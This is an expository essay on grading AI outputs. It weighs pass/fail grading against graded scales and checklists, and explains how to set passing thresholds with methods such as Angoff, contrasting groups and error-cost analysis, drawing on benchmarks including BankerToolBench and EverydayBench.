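A comparison shows which of two outputs a rater thinks is better, but not whether either reaches the threshold for adequacy. If outputs A and B both got worse by the same amount, a rater who preferred A would still prefer it. The kettle summary beats one that says "replacement", but the shop can't learn from that whether the wrong date is acceptable. A win is evidence of adequacy only if the team already knows that the losing output was adequate and the rater judged both by the same criteria.

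Comparisons are popular partly because raters seem to find them easier. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), GPT-4o judged how relevant passages were to a search query. Its agreement with human judgments was 0.849 when it chose between two passages, 0.434 when it labeled passages relevant or not, and 0.215 when it graded them on a four-level scale. But the comparisons had an advantage because the study used only pairs that people had graded differently, and the figures don't all measure the same thing. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, reaching 19,900 (200 × 199 / 2) for 200 outputs.

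Asking a judge to rank outputs while grading them doesn't reliably improve the grades. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Likert or Not*, using search results from ten datasets and four models as judges. Ranking and grading together separated relevant from irrelevant results better than grading each result alone in 10 of the 40 model-dataset combinations, and worse in at least 15.

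### The case for pass or fail

Hamel Husain, who teaches a course with Shreya Shankar on evaluating AI products, recommends pass or fail grades for almost everything. He gives his reasons in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide he describes as opinions about what works in most cases.

He first says that neighbouring points are hard to tell apart. One rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the time they spend arguing about it would be better spent on the next output. LLM judges seem to have similar trouble. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which also used search results, the judges' kappa with human raters was consistently lower for graded labels than for two labels, although more levels always give raters more ways to disagree.

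But switching to two grades doesn't help raters who can't tell a 3 from a 4 if a pass means a 4 or better. It only removes disagreements about 1s and 2s, or 4s and 5s, which never affected the decision. The team also can no longer tell which outputs nearly passed. A summary with one wrong date and a summary with the wrong remedy may both fail, though an agent could fix the date in seconds. *Beyond Yes and No* (2023) found that LLMs struggled to sort partly relevant documents into two classes, and offered them "somewhat relevant" as a third.

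Husain also says that raters choose the middle of a scale to avoid hard decisions, a habit called central tendency. Pass-or-fail grading prevents this, but it records a doubtful pass the same way as a confident one. A scale of 1 to 4 also has no middle option, and it shows which outputs were borderline. Asking an LLM judge how confident it is may not help, because the judges in the 2026 study were over 95% confident in their yes-or-no verdicts even when they were wrong.

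He claims that a graded scale needs more outputs to detect a real difference between two systems. Whether it does depends on where on the scale the difference lies. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs get a 1, 15% a 2, 30% a 3, 35% a 4 and 15% a 5, and a grade of 4 or higher is a pass. The table shows roughly how many outputs from each version a standard significance test would need for an 80% chance of detecting each of three improvements.

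| Improvement | Pass rate | Mean grade | Outputs needed, using pass rate | Outputs needed, using mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades rise throughout, to 3%, 10%, 27%, 40% and 20% | 50% to 60% | 3.40 to 3.64 | 385 | 290 |
| One output in ten goes from 3 to 4 | 50% to 60% | 3.40 to 3.50 | 385 | 1,800 |
| Every 1 and 2 becomes a 3 | stays at 50% | 3.40 to 3.65 | no number is enough | 210 |

Husain is right when the improvement happens at the threshold, because unchanged grades then dilute it in the mean. When quality rises across the whole scale, the mean needs fewer outputs to show the improvement. If the system stops making its worst mistakes but its outputs still score below 4, the pass rate shows none of the progress. A team early in development will often be in that position.

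The remaining reason is that somebody has to decide whether an output is good enough, and pass or fail makes the rater decide. It also makes each rater choose a threshold. With the original grades above, a rater who would accept a 3 passes 80% of outputs and a rater who wants a 4 passes 50%, even if they see the same faults. If they had recorded the levels, a manager could apply one threshold to both sets of grades and change it later without having the outputs regraded.

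*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* offers some evidence for separating grading from the pass/fail decision. Judges overrated a smaller share of passages when they gave graded labels, which were then converted using a fixed cut-off, than when they answered yes or no directly. They tended to avoid calling a passage irrelevant and often called it marginally relevant instead. Setting the cut-off above "marginally relevant" corrects many of those mistakes, whereas a judge that can only answer yes or no may say yes to the same passages.

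Husain has partial answers to these objections. In an earlier guide, which Willison (2024) summarises, he has one expert decide whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and write a critique explaining each verdict. The critique can record that a summary failed only because of a date. Relying on one expert also keeps the threshold steady, though colleagues have to infer it from the critiques.

### Adding up several yes-or-no questions

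To follow gradual progress, Husain suggests splitting a quality into several checks. Instead of grading accuracy from 1 to 5, a rater records that an output includes four of the five expected facts. The score is then the share of questions with a yes:

S = (1/N) · Σ aᵢ

where N is the number of questions and aᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, gives the usual argument for this approach. A judge that has to combine many qualities into one number gives results that are hard to reproduce or explain, while a verdict on a single criterion is simpler.

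The most detailed evidence comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*. They wrote starting questions for qualities such as fluency and relevance, had GPT-4o expand and filter the list, and gave it to 12 LLM judges. They mainly compared this checklist with G-Eval, in which the judge gives each quality a single score. Agreement across all 12 judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the checklist on news summaries, and from 0.06 to 0.45 on chat replies. They also converted G-Eval's scores to two grades and found that the change of format alone didn't explain the gain.

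The judges' correlation with human grades improved less evenly. On summaries, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but that of the best G-Eval judge, Mistral Large, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. The checklist therefore helped mainly by making the choice of judge matter less. It is less clear that checklists help people agree. Three people who used the checklist to grade relevance reached a kappa of 0.53, while Lee and colleagues put agreement among the original human raters of these summaries at about 0.7. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different judgments. Each person also had to give about 2,000 answers to grade 20 summaries.

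Easy questions can inflate a checklist score. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a chatbot was given a fact about concertgoers suing a band and replied vaguely that it had heard that before and "it was really cool". The judge answered eight yes-or-no questions about how natural the reply was. It answered yes to seven, including those on grammar, tone and clarity, and no only to whether each sentence related to the topic, for a score of 0.88. Human raters also found the reply natural, so the score is fair as a measure of naturalness. But a team that used this checklist to decide whether replies were good enough would accept one with almost no content.

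Weights could reduce the influence of easy questions, but they are hard to estimate. Lee and colleagues derived weights from a fifth of the human grades, and the weighted score matched people better for only 2 of the 12 judges. Those weights were also meant to predict human grades, not to reflect how much harm each fault does. Overlapping questions add hidden weight too, because an output loses points several times for the same fault. *Prosa* describes a procedure for splitting broad criteria and removing overlapping ones.

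Checklists work best for qualities that can be divided into facts. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method called BinEval. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, BinEval had the best average correlation with human grades on summaries, 0.563, but a version of G-Eval did better on relevance. An older method that asks one yes-or-no question per quality had almost no correlation with human grades of fluency, which suggests that a single question was too coarse. For legal answers, *Thomson* (2026) describes a judge that writes new criteria for each question from an expert's reference answer. The researchers report that its grades were much closer to those of four legal experts than were the grades of a judge giving a single score, which had a correlation below 0.4 with the experts' grades.

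Lee and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A long text may be clear in its first half and confused in its second, so neither yes nor no is right. Very poor chat replies also tended to fail every question on one quality, which made it hard to tell bad replies from worse ones. The wording of the questions needs checking too. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tests judges by asking both "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A consistent judge should say yes to only one of them, and a team can test its own list the same way.

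A team still has to turn the check results into a decision. Husain discourages complicated weighted totals, because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what improved for users. He prefers the share of outputs that pass every check, which is a much stricter measure than the average. If an output has ten checks and an independent 98% chance of passing each, the average score is 98%, but only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of outputs pass them all. Adding an eleventh check lowers that figure even if the outputs haven't changed. Husain also suggests separate rates for faults that should block a release and faults the team can tolerate, much like FrontierCode's blockers and non-blockers.

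### How many points?

Psychologists have disagreed about the best number of points on a rating scale since the 1920s. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person rated five aspects of the service on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. Most repeated their ratings one to three weeks later, and the correlation between the two sets was used to measure *reliability*. Preston and Colman also measured *discrimination*, or how clearly the ratings separated people who gave the place a high overall mark from those who gave it a low one.

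Godfrey and colleagues had GPT-4o grade search results on scales of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 levels, then sorted the results by grade. They scored the order of the top ten against human judgments, where 1 is a perfect order. The last column shows the average score over ten datasets.

| Points | Reliability (people) | Discrimination (people) | Search ranking (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 | 0.527 |
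| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 0.568 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 0.574 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 | – |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 | 0.571 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | – |

Both studies support using more than two levels, and neither finds much benefit beyond about seven to nine. Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points. Respondents rated how well each scale let them express their feelings, giving the two-point scale 18 out of 100 and the ten-point scale 76. They did find the two-point scale slightly quicker to use.

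This evidence against pass or fail is weaker than it looks. Preston and Colman's reliability figure measures whether people give the same answers some weeks later, not whether two raters agree about an output. Their respondents were reporting their own experiences and had no rubric. The discrimination figures come from totals over five questions, so the two-point scale was effectively a short checklist. Its totals correlated at 0.83 with the overall mark, compared with 0.89 for the best scales, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result supports adding up yes-or-no answers more than it counts against it.

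The search study has a built-in bias towards fine scales. A judge that sorts 100 results into "relevant" and "not relevant" leaves the order within each group undecided, which lowers its ranking score. A team that only wants to know which outputs pass doesn't need that order. More levels also didn't help on every dataset. On Touché, a collection of arguments, the score fell from 0.427 with two levels to 0.359 with eleven. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general instructions about relevance didn't suit the task, in which case adding levels would only have measured the wrong quality in more detail.

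In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six LLM judges graded 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) between the students' average grade and the models' average was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale.

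Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study tested the range of numbers and not how finely raters divided it. The results therefore don't show that six levels are better than eleven. The study had no pass-or-fail condition. The best range was 0 to 5 on four benchmarks, 0 to 100 for judging whether sentences had similar meanings, and 0 to 10 for answers to open-ended questions.

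The task and the judge affected agreement more than the range did. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity but 0.582 for summaries. On the same scale, it was 0.816 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.596 with the small model Mistral 7B. A team that already grades from 0 to 10 would probably gain more from a better judge than from a new range.

Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Response*, argue for choosing the number of levels that mean something to the people using them. This is the most practical advice for a team with a decision to make. If an agent can send a summary, correct it or discard it, three described levels are enough, and a fourth is useful only if it would lead her to a different action. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) also notes that graded judgments are more subjective than yes-or-no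 ones and need more detailed guidelines and training.

Describing each level of a scale may help LLM judges less than it helps people. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts that only named a quality with prompts that defined it and described all five levels. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human grades rose only from 0.468 to 0.469. The correlation for Llama 3 8B, a small model, rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3's fell. Current models may follow such descriptions better. The team still needs the descriptions, because without them nobody can say what a 3 means or whether it should pass.

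### Averages and equal steps

Grades from 1 to 5 rank outputs, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Taking a mean assumes that all the steps are equal. A shop comparing two systems that each summarise 100 complaints could check this assumption by recording how long its staff spend dealing with summaries of each grade.

| Grade | Staff time per summary | System A | System B |
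|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 minute | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | none | 50 | 20 |
| **Mean grade** | | **3.9** | **3.8** |
| **Total staff time** | | **1,230 minutes** | **160 minutes** |

System A has the higher mean score but takes up nearly eight times as much staff time. Raising a score from 1 to 3 saves 57 minutes and raising it from 3 to 5 saves only 3 minutes, yet both count as two points in the mean.

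Some comparisons are safe whatever the size of the steps. Let v₁ to v₅ be the true values of the five grades, and let Pₖ be the share of outputs with grade k or higher. The average value is

v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)·P₂ + (v₃ − v₂)·P₃ + (v₄ − v₃)·P₄ + (v₅ − v₄)·P₅

The ordinary mean sets every step in brackets to 1. If one system's share of outputs at or above each grade is at least as large as the other's, its average is at least as high for any steps that aren't negative, so the mean can't put the two systems in the wrong order. This was true of the system whose grades rose throughout. It isn't true of A and B, because A has more 5s but only 80% of its summaries reach a 3, while all of B's do. A team can check this by listing these shares for each system, which also gives the pass rate for every threshold.

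Checklists and MQM have a similar problem. A plain checklist counts every yes equally, and with MQM someone has to decide how many minor errors equal a critical one. But MQM's weights are explicit, so users can change them and see whether the ranking of systems changes.

Converting grades from one scale to another also assumes equal steps. Preston and Colman put their ratings on a common range of 0 to 100 with the formula

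(rating − 1) / (number of points − 1) × 100

which turns a 4 out of 5 into 75. A rater who worked on a 0 to 100 scale from the start might not have given 75. Li and colleagues checked this by converting each LLM judge's grades to a common range and comparing them across the three scales. The grades matched closely for sentence similarity, but for answers to open-ended questions the intraclass correlation was 0.868 for Llama 3.3 and only 0.479 for Mistral 7B. A team that changes its scale should therefore grade some of the same outputs on both before it carries over a threshold.

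## How to choose the passing threshold

Many teams take the threshold from the labels on the grading scale. Faria, Moin and colleagues did so for mental-health advice in Bangla in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026). Three models answered real help requests from Bangladesh, and a fourth, Grok 4, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on emotional sensitivity, cultural fit, clarity and ethical soundness. The researchers accepted answers with a mean score of 4 or more, revised those from 2.5 to just under 4, and rejected the rest. They say these cutoffs follow the meaning of the points on a five-point scale.

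That explanation works better for 4 than for 2.5, which is neither a point on the scale nor its middle. The cutoffs are also the same for a request about a breakup and one about self-destructive thoughts, where bad advice could lead to someone's death. Psychologists' own answers about self-destructive thoughts averaged about 4.9, so a model's answer could pass and still be much worse than a professional's. But two psychologists reviewed the accepted answers, so the exact cutoff matters less in this study than it would in an automatic system.

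Other researchers pick a round number. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) has an LLM judge grade several qualities from 0 to 10 and passes an answer only if every grade is at least 6. People applied the same rubric and threshold to 100 answers from each of two benchmarks and agreed with the judge's verdict on 98% and 96%. This shows that people and the judge can apply the rule consistently, but it isn't evidence that 6 is the right threshold, because the researchers gave that number to both.

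Some evaluators borrow the pass mark of a human exam. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) compares models with the 70% that some certification exams require of a minimally qualified candidate. But an exam tests only a sample of what a person knows, and employers infer from the score how the person will handle work it didn't cover. A model with the same score may fail at work that a qualified person could do.

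A pass mark can also make a small difference look large. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models answered essay questions from the Thai bar exam, where the pass mark is 15 out of 30. The paper reports that two models (25%) passed, compared with 36% of the 42 students. But the scores it lists include 20, 20 and 16, which would make three passes, or 38%. Counting the model that scored 16 changes whether the models look worse than the students or about as good.

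Thresholds can also be based on the model's own outputs. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (Yasuno, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on photographs of damaged bridges. Its length limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles of length among 800 of its own reports. These limits can catch unusual outputs, but about a tenth of those 800 reports would fall outside them regardless of the model's quality.

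### What would justify a threshold

Specialists in educational testing have studied this problem for decades. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), presents the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a *passing score* and a *performance standard*. The passing score is a point on the scale, and the performance standard is the lowest level of performance adequate for some purpose.

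For the kettle summaries, 80% on a checklist could be the passing score. The performance standard might be that a support agent can offer the right remedy without opening the complaint. The threshold is justified if summaries that score 80% or more usually meet that standard and those that score lower usually don't.

The module also quotes a definition of standard setting that doesn't mention a "true" cutoff. On this view, people have to judge what is adequate, and a good procedure makes them do so openly and consistently. That seems right about the performance standard, since nobody can discover how much inconvenience a shop should tolerate. But the shop can test whether a score of 80% predicts that agents will offer the right remedy.

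Most AI benchmarks have no passing threshold. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) points out that developers build them to evaluate and rank models, and ranking doesn't require a threshold.

A threshold can't be interpreted without its rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of 30 criteria. That standard may be no more lenient than 80% on another test, because its criteria may be much harder to meet. Suppose a shop's kettle summary meets three of four criteria, or 75%. If the shop adds two criteria that every summary meets, such as "is in English" and "is one sentence long", the same summary scores five out of six, or 83%, and passes a threshold of 80%.

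### Angoff's method: estimates for a barely adequate output

Angoff's method, which exam boards use widely, takes the difficulty of the criteria into account. It also works before the team has any outputs. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, a study of training for a lung treatment, sets out three steps for grading students. For model outputs, they would be:

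1. The experts describe a barely adequate output, such as a summary that an agent could only just use.
2. Each expert separately estimates, for every criterion, the probability that such an output would meet it.
3. The team averages the estimates for each criterion and adds up the averages. Experts whose estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points explain their reasons and try to agree.

Three experts might give these estimates for the kettle summaries:

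| Criterion | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right remedy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Right product | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Right fault | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correct dates | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **3.25** | **2.80** | **2.35** | **2.80** |

The threshold is 2.8 out of 4 criteria, or 70%. A summary can only meet a whole number of criteria, so it needs three to pass. If expert A alone set the threshold, a summary would need all four. Experts A and C differ by 40 points on the fault, so they would have to discuss it.

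The experts' average estimate of 0.90 for the remedy is too low. It means they expect one barely adequate summary in ten to name the wrong remedy, but the shop considers such a summary useless, so the estimate should be 1. Correcting it only raises the total to 2.9, and a summary with the wrong remedy can still pass by meeting the other three criteria. The shop would do better to make the remedy a gate and use Angoff's method for the other three. Their averages add up to 1.9, so a summary would need the right remedy and any two of the other criteria to pass.

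In *Angoff anchor statements*, Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) object that exam boards describe the borderline candidate inconsistently, and often in ways that lead judges to think about how difficult a question is. They want judges to consider how important each item is and what every candidate should achieve. This advice suits model outputs well. If experts know that models often get dates wrong, they may lower their estimate for dates, which lowers the threshold even though the model's difficulty with dates doesn't affect whether the agent needs them.

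No published study appears to have used Angoff's method to set a threshold for model outputs, but researchers have used models as the experts when applying it to an exam. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4, to estimate how many minimally competent students would answer each question in a medical exam correctly. The researchers note that working out what a minimally competent student can do is mentally demanding.

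If teachers find it hard to imagine a borderline student, experts will probably also struggle to imagine a borderline output from a model they have barely used. Angoff's method is therefore best used to set a provisional threshold, which a team can replace once users have judged real outputs.

### Contrasting groups: judgments of real outputs

In the contrasting-groups method, experts sort real cases into adequate and inadequate, and the team looks for the score that best separates the two groups. For model outputs, the people who would use them say whether each one is acceptable, without seeing its score. Other raters score the same outputs with the rubric. Suppose support agents judge 200 complaint summaries and accept 120 of them:

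| Rubric score | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 48 | 4 | 92% |
| 80–89% | 42 | 8 | 84% |
| 70–79% | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| 60–69% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Below 60% | 3 | 32 | 9% |
| **Total** | **120** | **80** | **60%** |

The usual cutoff is the score at which the distributions for the acceptable and unacceptable groups cross, which here is 80%. Each score band above 80% contains a larger share of the acceptable group than of the unacceptable group, and the reverse is true below it.

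A statistic called *Youden's J* leads to the same cutoff:

J = share of acceptable outputs that pass − share of unacceptable outputs that pass

With a threshold of 80%, 90 of the 120 acceptable summaries pass and so do 12 of the 80 unacceptable ones. J, the pass rate for acceptable summaries minus the pass rate for unacceptable ones, is therefore 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. J is 0.55 at a threshold of 70% and 0.35 at 90%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, recommends the threshold with the highest J. It also advises choosing the threshold using labelled outputs that are not in the final test. Otherwise, the threshold may partly reflect accidents of one sample and look better than it is.

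The resulting threshold applies only to the raters who gave the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a cutoff of 4 out of 6 on essays. The share of essays that a human rater passed and an LLM judge failed ranged from 11% to 86%, depending on the judge.

### BankerToolBench: a threshold from bankers' ratings

Lau, Dücker and colleagues, most of them at the company Handshake AI, used a version of the contrasting-groups method in *BankerToolBench* (April 2026). The benchmark has 100 tasks typical of a junior investment banker's work, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger. The tasks took bankers five hours on average. Each task's rubric has an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria, which bankers weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. An AI agent checks the model's files against the rubric, and the score is the weighted share of criteria the files meet.

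Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this score is hard to interpret on its own. To find out what score was good enough, they collected 172 ratings from 21 bankers of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The bankers answered the question "How close is this to something you'd send to your VP or MD?", meaning a senior colleague. They could choose from five answers:

1. of no use, so the banker would have to start again
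2. seriously flawed, but worth rescuing
3. sound in parts, with some real mistakes to correct
4. nearly ready, with only small changes to make
5. ready to send unchanged

None of the bankers chose the fifth answer for any output. The researchers therefore counted a 4 or a 5 as acceptable, which in practice meant work that needed light edits. They then looked for the threshold T with the highest *relative risk*:

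Relative risk = P(acceptable, given a score of at least T) / P(acceptable, given a score below T)

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.8. Outputs that scored at least 0.8 were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those that scored less. The researchers compared this relative risk with how well one banker's rating predicted another's. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to call an output acceptable when the first had called it acceptable as when the first had not. They conclude that the score predicts a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's opinion does.

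This is less reassuring than it sounds, because when one banker gave an output one of the better ratings, another agreed well under half the time. The ratio also doesn't show what share of passing outputs are acceptable. It would be about 3.3 whether 60% of outputs above the threshold and 18% of those below it were acceptable, or only 20% and 6%.

Choosing the threshold with the highest relative risk can also be a mistake. Among thresholds of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for the complaint summaries, 60% has by far the highest relative risk, at 8.3, because almost no acceptable summaries score below it. But 48 of the 80 unacceptable summaries would pass. Lau and colleagues appear to have used the same 172 ratings to choose their threshold and to calculate its relative risk, so the relative risk would probably be somewhat lower on new ratings.

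The bankers' ratings may have been too generous as well. In a separate comparison of outputs, many bankers admitted they had missed critical checks, such as whether the model had calculated key spreadsheet values with formulas or typed them in. If users accept work with faults they haven't noticed, some low-scoring outputs end up in the acceptable group, and the threshold comes out too low.

With the threshold at 0.8, GPT-5.4 passed 16% of the tasks, the best result of the nine models, and nearly half of the models passed no more than 4%. GPT-5.4 passed 13% of the tasks on all three attempts. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these pass rates are weak evidence of what AI can do in banking now. A team that applied the threshold to a newer model would need some new ratings, because that model might make different kinds of errors.

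### Error costs: how cautious to be

A threshold should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that an output is adequate, C_FA the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

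Suppose accepting a bad summary costs the shop £90, because the shop sends a kettle instead of a refund and has to correct the mistake. Rejecting a good summary costs £10 of an agent's time. The shop should accept a summary only if the probability that it is adequate exceeds 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.9. If both mistakes cost the same, a probability above 0.5 is enough.

A rubric score isn't a probability, but the agents' judgments can convert one into the other. In the table of 200 summaries, only those that score 90% or more have a better than 0.9 chance of being acceptable. With equal costs, the shop could accept everything from 70% up, since 53% of the summaries in the 70–79% band are acceptable. Adding up the cost of all the mistakes gives the same answers:

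| Threshold | Bad summaries passed | Good summaries failed | J | Cost if every mistake costs £10 | Cost at £90 and £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 3 | 0.38 | £510 | £4,350 |
| 70% | 28 | 12 | 0.55 | £400 | £2,640 |
| 80% | 12 | 30 | 0.60 | £420 | £1,380 |
| 90% | 4 | 72 | 0.35 | £760 | £1,080 |

The best threshold is 80% by Youden's J, 70% if both kinds of mistake cost the same, and 90% at the shop's actual costs. J gives the two groups equal weight regardless of their size or the cost of mistakes, so a team that can estimate its costs has no reason to use it.

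Teams that can't say how much worse one kind of mistake is than another can work backwards from a threshold they already use. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a testing programme would reject a draft exam question. Flagging questions at a 0.25 probability of rejection instead of 0.5 catches more bad questions but also flags more good ones. If the probabilities are accurate, the lower threshold makes sense when letting a bad question through is three times as bad as flagging a good one. The team can then ask whether three times is about right, which is easier than judging 0.25 directly.

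The best threshold changes when the model improves. Suppose a new model produces 180 acceptable summaries out of 200, and the scores within the acceptable and unacceptable groups are spread as before. The 80–89% band would contain 63 acceptable summaries and 2 unacceptable ones, so 97% would be acceptable. The shop could lower its threshold from 90% to 80% without changing its cost estimates.

Costs can also set the pass rate a whole system needs. If a bad summary costs £90, and an agent can check a summary for £2 and always catches a bad one, leaving summaries unchecked saves money only if fewer than 2.2% (2/90) are bad. The system therefore needs a pass rate above 97.8% to run without checks. A model that names the wrong remedy in 8% of summaries has a pass rate of at most 92%, which is too low even if the staff it replaces did worse.

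The main difficulty is deciding which losses to count. The shop pays for the kettle and the agent's time, but it may leave out the customer's extra two weeks of waiting for her refund. In BankerToolBench, bankers estimated the chance of a bad outcome, such as losing a deal, if they submitted the work unedited. Those estimates could be a starting point for a threshold based on losses, but somebody would still have to judge how bad each outcome was.

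The formula also helps little when a mistake could be catastrophic. If a fatal dose in a medical summary counts as 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary check, the summary should pass only if the probability that it is safe is above 0.9999. A few hundred labelled summaries can't establish a probability that high, so a doctor or pharmacist would have to check every dose.

### Why a mean may need a gate

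A team that sets its threshold on the mean grade can approve two very different systems. Suppose one system gets 90 5s and 10 1s on 100 outputs, while another gets 60 5s and 40 4s. Both have a mean of 4.6 and pass a threshold of 4.5. But if a grade of 1 means the customer was offered the wrong remedy, the first system does this to 10 customers in every 100 and the second to none. The team could add a second requirement, such as no more than one grade of 1 per 100 outputs.

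Averaging several criteria within one output causes the same problem. If an output has n equally weighted criteria on a scale of 1 to 5 and must average at least T, then the lowest grade it can get on one criterion and still pass is

5 − n × (5 − T)

as long as it gets a 5 on all the others and the result isn't below 1. Faria and colleagues used four criteria and a threshold of 4, so the lowest grade is 5 − 4 × 1 = 1. Their rule would therefore accept advice with the worst possible grade for ethical soundness if its other grades were perfect. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would require at least a 3 on every criterion, but it would also reject an answer with a 4 on everything. A gate on ethical soundness deals with the dangerous answers directly.

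In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) graded the same outputs with and without a gate. Three models translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Ten came from an expository work with published English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that had none. Experts marked the errors using MQM, with 25 penalty points for a critical error, and calculated a score out of 100. A score of 95 or more was a "high pass", meaning the translation was good enough for grasping Galen's main claims. A score from 87 to just under 95 was a "low pass", meaning the translation conveyed the gist but might mislead. Anything lower was a fail.

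The researchers chose these cutoffs partly by looking at the scores, so they could influence the pass rates. Their alternative scheme keeps the cutoffs but fails any translation with a critical error.

| Translations | Pass on score alone | Pass with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Expository work, all models | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Drug recipes, all models | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| Drug recipes, Claude | 70% | 40% |
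| Drug recipes, Gemini | 70% | 50% |
| Drug recipes, ChatGPT | 50% | 40% |

On the recipes, applying the gate moves Claude from joint first to joint last. However, each model translated only ten passages, so one translation changes a model's pass rate by ten percentage points.

All nine translations that the gate failed had been low passes, which the penalty for a critical error explains. The passages have about 215 Greek words, so by that count one critical error deducts 25 / 215 × 100, or about 12 points, and leaves a score of at most 88. That is too low for a high pass, which requires 95, but just enough for a low pass, which requires 87.

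Which scheme is better depends on the reader. Zainaldin and colleagues think the gate suits readers who can't check the Greek, since one wrong ingredient could make a whole recipe untrustworthy. An expert who can spot and correct the error may still find the translation useful.

In BankerToolBench, a gate makes an even larger difference. Bankers checked that failing any of the highest-weighted criteria would make the work unacceptable to share with a client. GPT-5.4's work passed on 16% of tasks with the threshold of 0.8, but met all of these criteria on only 2%, so at least seven in eight of its passing outputs had a fault that should keep them from a client. The 16% therefore greatly overstates the share of work ready for clients, but this doesn't make the threshold wrong, because the bankers had rated whether the work was nearly ready for a senior colleague, who could correct it.

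### How much the exact number matters

Huang, Wang and colleagues tested how much their results in *EverydayBench* (November 2026) depended on the passing threshold. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a bag for under $75 or planning a trip. An LLM judge grades each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, a result needs a weighted average of at least 4.25, which is 85% of the maximum, and no part may score below 3. Huang and colleagues recalculated the pass rates of 19 combinations of model and agent software with other cutoffs. The last column shows how closely the ranking at each cutoff matches the one at 85%, where 1 means the two are identical.

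| Cutoff | All results | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Match with ranking at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 74.0% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 67.5% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 49.4% | 1 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 0.868 |

The same work by Opus 5.5 has a pass rate of 86% or 12%, depending on the cutoff. Huang and colleagues justify the 85% cutoff by noting that the average part must be better than "good", which again relies on the scale's labels. They checked the judge's grades of individual parts against human grades, but that doesn't show whether users would be satisfied with a result that scores 85%. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the best agents complete about half of everyday tasks well enough.

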